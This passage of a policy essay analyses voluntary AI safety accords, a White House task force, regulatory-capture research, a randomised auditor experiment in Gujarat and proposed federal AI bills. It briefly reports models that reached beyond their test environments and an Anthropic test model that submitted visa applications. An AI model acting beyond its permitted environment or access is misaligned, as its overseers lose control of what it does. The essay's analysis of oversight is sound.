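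The order of these steps is a weakness because the deadline for hiring an auditor comes a month before the deadline for the minimum standards that the auditor will presumably check. An auditor who helps shape those standards could make them stricter, but one who wants to keep the client has little reason to press for requirements the client might fail. The standards will also be internal to each lab, so two labs could pass their audits by meeting very different requirements.

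The accord still goes further than SB-53 on outside audits. California dropped mandatory ones when SB 1047 failed, but the six companies have now promised to have them. Whether voluntary audits protect the public as well as legally required ones would depend on what happens when an auditor finds a problem that is expensive to fix.

| Document | Date | Who signed or adopted it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
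| White House commitments | July 2023 to July 2024 | 16 companies | None |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Labs including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with xAI in part and without Meta | One way to comply with a binding law |
| SB-53 | September 2025 | California | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House review framework | August 2026 | The White House, which has not published it | Officially voluntary |
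| Accord on Super Intelligence, or Joint Commitment | 29 September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | None |
| Standards body modelled on FINRA | Proposed July 2026 | Nobody yet; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on it | None yet |

In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, an article for the Brookings Institution, former Federal Communications Commission chairman Tom Wheeler (2026) opposes the accord because it leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

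Wheeler's description is accurate, since each company writes its own standards and hires its own auditor. But his objection is strongest if the accord replaces a law. As an addition to SB-53 and the European rules, the accord has almost no downside for the public and may catch some failures. The companies can also defend it on practical grounds, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, and legislation might have taken years.

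The administration does seem to see the accord as a substitute for regulation. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation that the president continues to oppose. Zuckerberg, by contrast, told reporters the accord was only a start.

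If Congress acts later, the standards that the companies adopt in January would be an obvious first draft, much as their safety frameworks were for California. The companies' present choices could therefore last longer than voluntary promises usually do.

Britain has taken a slightly different route to voluntary pledges. In December, after about two months of negotiation, several labs signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that a nonprofit, the Ditchley Foundation, drafted the text. An outside drafter can keep the labs from choosing all the words, but the labs can still decline to sign, so the public gets only limited protection.

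### A task force that could hand standards to industry

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

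*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may permit the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. This would give the plan for an AI version of FINRA an official sponsor, but the new body would lack FINRA's legal footing, because the SEC supervises FINRA under a law passed by Congress. A later president could withdraw the permission as easily as Clayton could grant it.

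The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The companies' January deadlines come before the task force's own, so industry standards may already be in place when it decides what to recommend.

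The Super Intelligence Force has not simply deferred to the labs. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action" or a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the leaders did not specify a penalty, and no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting.

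Michael is responsible for building a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches and other failures. Such a system could be very useful, because the labs know about these problems first. But Anthropic would be reporting its own failures to a senior official of the department that has labelled it a security risk and is fighting it in court. A lab in that position might reasonably fear that an honest report would be used as evidence against it. To encourage candour, the government would have to show that it treats similar reports the same way, whichever lab sends them.

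### What research on industry influence has found

Interviews are one way to study how firms influence rules. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly about weak rules, no rules, or rules that favour some goals over others. They described these channels of influence:

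| Channel | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials get | 9 |
| Status that makes officials defer to the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The accord fits the most common answer, because discussions that start with internal controls and audits are less likely to reach licences or limits on training. But the counts measure how many experts thought of a channel, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Capture researchers may also be quicker than others to see capture.

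Yew and Judge (2025) argued in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that labs' technical work, such as evaluations and alignment techniques, can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The history of SB-53 partly supports this argument, since a company's evaluation method became the structure of a law. The argument is less useful for judging a particular practice, because a sincere safety test and a strategic one may look the same. A lab that wanted only to protect the public would also publish its tests and recommend them to officials.

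Federal agencies usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a binding rule, which gives researchers a record they can count. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information from 10 agencies. They removed short attachments, mass campaigns and duplicates, leaving 2,664 comments. They then used language models to extract the evidence each comment cited, and compared companies with universities, governments and civil society groups.

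Tran and colleagues found that, for comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence overall, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, as Wagner's idea of information capture suggests, their comments should contain more of it. All groups cited their own work, though a few organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations. Tran and colleagues concluded that public comments alone offer little support for information capture.

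This is useful counter-evidence, and the words "alone" and "comments" matter. A citation count cannot show whose advice officials followed. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research by Susan Yackee and others, who found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. They also describe a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them.

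Companies with better access may also have less need to write comments. The labs discussed the August framework with officials at the White House, and their executives signed the accord there. Neither step involved the public process that Tran and colleagues studied. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked Trump to release the framework and develop it openly. A comment process would let researchers compare what the labs requested with what they got, though it would not guarantee stricter standards.

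### Labs that ask for binding rules

The labs have also asked for rules that would constrain them. Hassabis's plan would end with compulsory testing, and OpenAI's blueprint would put state requirements into federal law. Amodei went furthest in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlining a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing for frontier labs, place evaluators inside them, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but under his law a lab might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

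Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, the investor who had pressed for a shorter federal review in May, called this plan "regulatory capture". The charge has a respected precedent in Stigler's and Peltzman's work on rules that protect large firms from smaller rivals. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $500 million.

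How much this applies to Amodei's plan depends on whom the law would cover. SB-53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a federal law could do the same. The waiting period would also be a poor way for a company to keep rivals out, because it would slow the labs with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give any developer the law doesn't cover a chance to catch up. Evaluators inside the labs and a government veto over training would reduce a lab's control over its own review, which is the opposite of what critics of the accord fear.

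Sacks's charge also falls short of Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because Amodei has made a proposal but policy has not changed. Sacks's own part in shortening the federal review is a somewhat better candidate for capture, since policy did change, but it is also unproven.

Still, a request for regulation is not strong proof of good intentions. Suppose a law would cost a lab $5 billion and has a 2% chance of passing. The expected cost of supporting it is $100 million, which the lab might recover through a better reputation with customers, recruits and officials. Federal legislation did look unlikely in autumn 2026. Trump opposed it, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change and "elusive" consensus had made an earlier congressional plan obsolete, according to Duball.

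Labs have changed what regulation they ask for. In 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, but two years later he warned that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. A lab's support is more convincing when a bill is close to passing and the lab cannot easily back out. Anthropic's endorsement of SB-53 meets both conditions fairly well, although the bill mostly required things that Anthropic was already doing. A better test would be whether labs support a bill with outside audits and a power to stop training when their support could decide the vote.

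## Ways to reward safety without rewarding loyalty

A government can keep rewarding cooperative labs but change what they must do to earn the reward. Published criteria, deadlines and court review make it harder for officials to favour loyal labs. Independent auditors and outside groups can make reviews more accurate. Publishing results, giving reviewers secure funding and limiting the jobs they can take later reduce what they gain by hiding bad news. The best evidence for any of these remedies comes from a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in India.

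### An experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as the companies that signed the White House accord will. The regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the average plant paid about $480 for an audit, although a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors probably reported readings they had not taken.

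Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges, which could not audit these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
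- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the rechecks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of particle readings from boiler chimneys were within the legal limit. When the same plants were measured independently, 59% of readings were above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors cannot explain the whole improvement.

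Plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers this estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues gave good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report, because the regulator usually threatened or imposed closure when a reading was more than ten times the limit but rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over it.

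Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together because they had too few plants to test each one alone. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. Without rechecks, for example, an auditor could pocket the higher fee. The regulator approved the reform in 2012 and put it into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which had funded the research. The new rules require that auditors be assigned at random (J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*).

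### What would carry over to AI evaluators

The central fund would be the easiest part to copy, because it works with any number of auditors. If labs paid into a fund and a public body hired the auditors, an auditor would not lose income by displeasing a lab.

Assigning testers at random would be harder in AI than assigning auditors was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms offered to do more audits than the new system needed in the first year of the experiment. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the labs that build them, and that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Even METR relies on labs for access to models and for computing credits. Choosing randomly among three testers who all need the same labs' goodwill would achieve little.

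Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes with their own computers and stable funding from government and philanthropy. Random assignment could do little good until something like this existed. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's business, as they would at an AI lab.

Rechecks would have to be more frequent for AI audits than in Gujarat. If each reading had an independent 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor in Gujarat who falsified ten readings had an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. At the same rate, an AI auditor who softened reports on three models would face only a 49% chance. Rechecking half of all models would raise this to 88%.

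The accuracy bonus would need a different formula for AI, because the danger of a model is much harder to measure than pollution. In Gujarat, the auditor and the rechecker measured the same chemical at the same place. Two honest teams testing an AI model may disagree because one finds a way around its guardrails that the other missed. A bonus for matching the recheck would discourage auditors from trying unusual methods. A better formula would penalise auditors only for missing serious flaws that the recheck finds, and pay them extra for flaws that nobody else has found.

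Making audits more honest would also do little if nobody acted on the results. The Commerce Department's testers cannot block a release, so a lab may have less to fear from a bad result than the dirtiest plants in Gujarat did.

### Published criteria and deadlines

If officials publish the criteria for delaying a model, labs have less reason to guess what officials want to hear. Outsiders can also check whether two labs with similar test results got similar treatment. The criteria should cover early access to models as well as public release. The Center for American Progress warns that under secret rules, officials could treat the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. This example is hypothetical, but no rule published so far would prevent it.

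The usual objection to fixed criteria is that they age quickly and labs can game them. A threshold that suits this year's models may miss what next year's can do, and a lab can train a model to do well on a test it has seen. Reviewers can reduce gaming by publishing the thresholds but keeping the test questions secret and changing them often. They can keep the thresholds current by revising them on a regular schedule and applying each change to every lab from the same date.

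Officials will still need some freedom to act on dangers that nobody foresaw, but they could be required to explain in writing each time they depart from the criteria. If they do so often, either the criteria are out of date or officials are using this freedom to favour certain labs, and the written reasons would help outsiders tell which.

Deadlines make it harder for officials to punish a lab by quietly delaying its review, but the FDA's experience suggests they can also push reviewers to decide before they are ready. If a model is cleared automatically when time runs out, the lab gains by answering questions slowly, but if the model stays blocked, officials can still punish the lab through delay. A reasonable compromise might be to stop the clock while a lab owes reviewers information, and to allow one extension of fixed length if a test result raises a specific concern.

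Slow review also does harm, especially when banks and hospitals need a new model to find flaws in their software. This is a good reason to hire more testers and let them start before a model is finished, but a weaker reason to shorten the tests. Giving defenders early access can also reduce the harm from waiting, provided the rules for choosing them are public.

### Court review

Judges can make officials justify a refusal, as Judge Lin did in Anthropic's California case. But Anthropic waited more than five months for her ruling, and an AI company's newest model may be out of date by then. Judges may also defer to the government on security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's other case. Court review of AI decisions would therefore need short deadlines, and the government would have to produce its evidence early.

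Fast courts could help labs that officials treat unfairly, but they would not correct reviews that are too easy, because the labs that get them have no reason to complain.

### A seat for outside groups

Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal, tripartism, would add a public-interest group to the dealings between regulator and firm. The group could see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations, and sue or prosecute under the same law if the regulator fails to act.

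A firm that wants a lenient deal must then win over the outside group as well as the regulator. Suppose a lab has a 30% chance of persuading reviewers to overlook a problem and a 10% chance of persuading the group. If the two chances are independent, the lab has a 3% chance of persuading both. In AI they may not be independent, because people move between labs, safety groups and government, and some groups depend on labs for access. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the seat, so that a group that became too friendly with the industry could lose it.

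An outside group can also be too aggressive. It might sue over trivial faults or block a sensible compromise, and the threat of a lawsuit could make firms less open with inspectors. If the White House chooses the group, it can pick an ally. Instead, any group that meets published conditions could apply, and a body outside the administration could select from the applicants.

Full access to information raises a security problem. To limit it, members of the group could get security clearances and read sensitive reports without taking copies. They could not tell the public what they had read, but they could take a concern to a judge or a congressional committee that was allowed to see the same evidence.

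### Making silence less valuable

Mandatory release of results makes it harder for a reviewer to hide a finding and for a politician to change one. It can fail if reviewers respond by writing vague reports, or if labs withdraw from voluntary testing to avoid bad publicity. A release rule would therefore work better if testing were compulsory.

Where some secrecy is necessary, reviewers could still promptly publish which model they tested, how long they tested it, whether it passed and what conditions they set. They could withhold the details of a flaw until the lab had fixed it. They could also file the full report with an inspector general or a committee of Congress on the day they finished, so that nobody could quietly rewrite it later, even if it stayed classified for years.

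A compulsory levy on labs would make a testing unit less dependent on politicians' annual budgets without letting labs choose whom to pay. A charge of 0.1% on a lab with $50 billion in revenue would raise $50 million, five times what the Commerce Department's testers are allocated in a year. Labs should owe the money whatever the result of the review and have no say in how the reviewers spend it. The drug-fee system meets the first condition but gives companies some influence over deadlines each time Congress renews it. One drawback of a levy on revenue is that reviewers' budgets would grow when labs sold more. Setting the budget several years ahead would weaken that link.

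Waiting periods stop a reviewer from moving straight to a lab after a favourable decision, but they can leave most of the reward in place. If a lab job pays $500,000 a year more than the alternatives and a reviewer has ten working years left, a two-year wait reduces the gain from $5 million to $4 million. The wait does more to disrupt a specific bargain, because the executive who hinted at a job may have left by the time it ends.

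Two years is also long enough for a tester's skills to become outdated, so a strict ban could drive away the people the government most needs. The government could pay testers during the wait, or limit the ban to labs whose models they had personally reviewed. But there are only about six leading labs, and a tester who had reviewed models from all of them would gain nothing from the narrower ban.

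### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the proposals before Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). It would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions were good enough. Smaller developers would have lighter duties. The table compares the bill with the remedies above, using Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and the bill's text (the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

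| Remedy | What the bill would do | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Set minimum requirements for safety frameworks through public rulemaking | Developers still choose their own risk thresholds |
| Deadlines | End emergency orders against a model after 45 or 90 days | The government can renew the longer orders if it makes a fresh finding |
| Release of results | Publish yearly compliance audits with redactions | Redactions may remove the most important findings |
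| Court review | Give developers a fast hearing and access to federal court, with the government having to justify its order | No similar route for challenging a lenient assessment |
| Independent funding | Bar financial ties between a developer and its compliance auditor, beyond payment for the work | Developers choose their own auditors and verifiers |
| Limits on conflicts of interest | Require verifiers to report their funding and check their staff's independence | The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules |
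| Outside groups | Let state attorneys general receive reports and enforce penalties | No seat for public-interest groups |

Under one of the bill's best provisions, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing. But the Commerce Department might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three organisations could do the work. Labs would also still choose their own verifiers, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. Paying verifiers from a common fund would be a simple improvement, and the department could start assigning verifiers to labs once there were enough of them.

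The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit surprise letters like the one Anthropic received in June. But an official who gave another reason, such as diversion to foreign military intelligence, might still be able to use export controls.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A less obvious weakness is that it lets the Commerce Department raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a developer match a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations using only 5 × 10²⁵, the bill would not cover the new model unless Congress passed another law.

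OpenAI has endorsed the bill (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, also endorsed it and praised its "strong auditing provisions" but asked for further changes. In September, LegiScan showed no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

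### The Senate's plans and the case for state laws

Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote on their own bill in September (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The power to block a model would give reviewers the kind of penalty that made honest audits matter in Gujarat. Without published criteria and quick court review, it would also give officials a stronger way to punish a lab they disliked. The Center for American Progress proposes also letting Congress overturn a restriction, but that might take too long to help a lab facing a short ban.

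The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies objected to such trades in a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). The coalition asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

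Labs fairly complain that 50 different rulebooks would be expensive. But a state regulator is a second reviewer that the White House does not control, which makes it harder for a lab to escape scrutiny by pleasing one administration. If Congress wants a single set of rules, it could keep much of this benefit by letting states enforce them, as the FRONTIER Act partly does.

### Disclosure and an independent standards board

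In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Tests before release reveal little about how a lab uses its unreleased models, so disclosure would make review more accurate. It would not by itself stop officials from favouring a lab. If only the government received the information, officials might gain another way to put pressure on labs they disliked.

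In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) doubts that any federal agency could be independent. He argues that since the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter in June, every agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president. A presidential appointee would be in charge under both the Senate plans for an office that could block models and a Treasury plan for a self-regulatory body reporting to a Treasury official. Gadinis proposes a private standards board and a corps of auditors, as in accounting.

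The history of international accounting standards shows how such a board could become independent. Professional accounting bodies founded the international standards board in 1973 and ran it themselves for decades. It changed after the SEC refused to recognise its rules. From 2001, board members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but not over its standards.

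This arrangement would suit AI well, because officials could reject an unsuitable board member but could not change the standards to help or hurt a particular lab. The board would still need a government willing to refuse recognition to weak standards, as the SEC was. The board would also have to decide who picks the auditors. Companies generally hire and pay their own financial auditors, and in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. An AI standards board that assigned auditors and paid them from a common fund would go further than accounting has.
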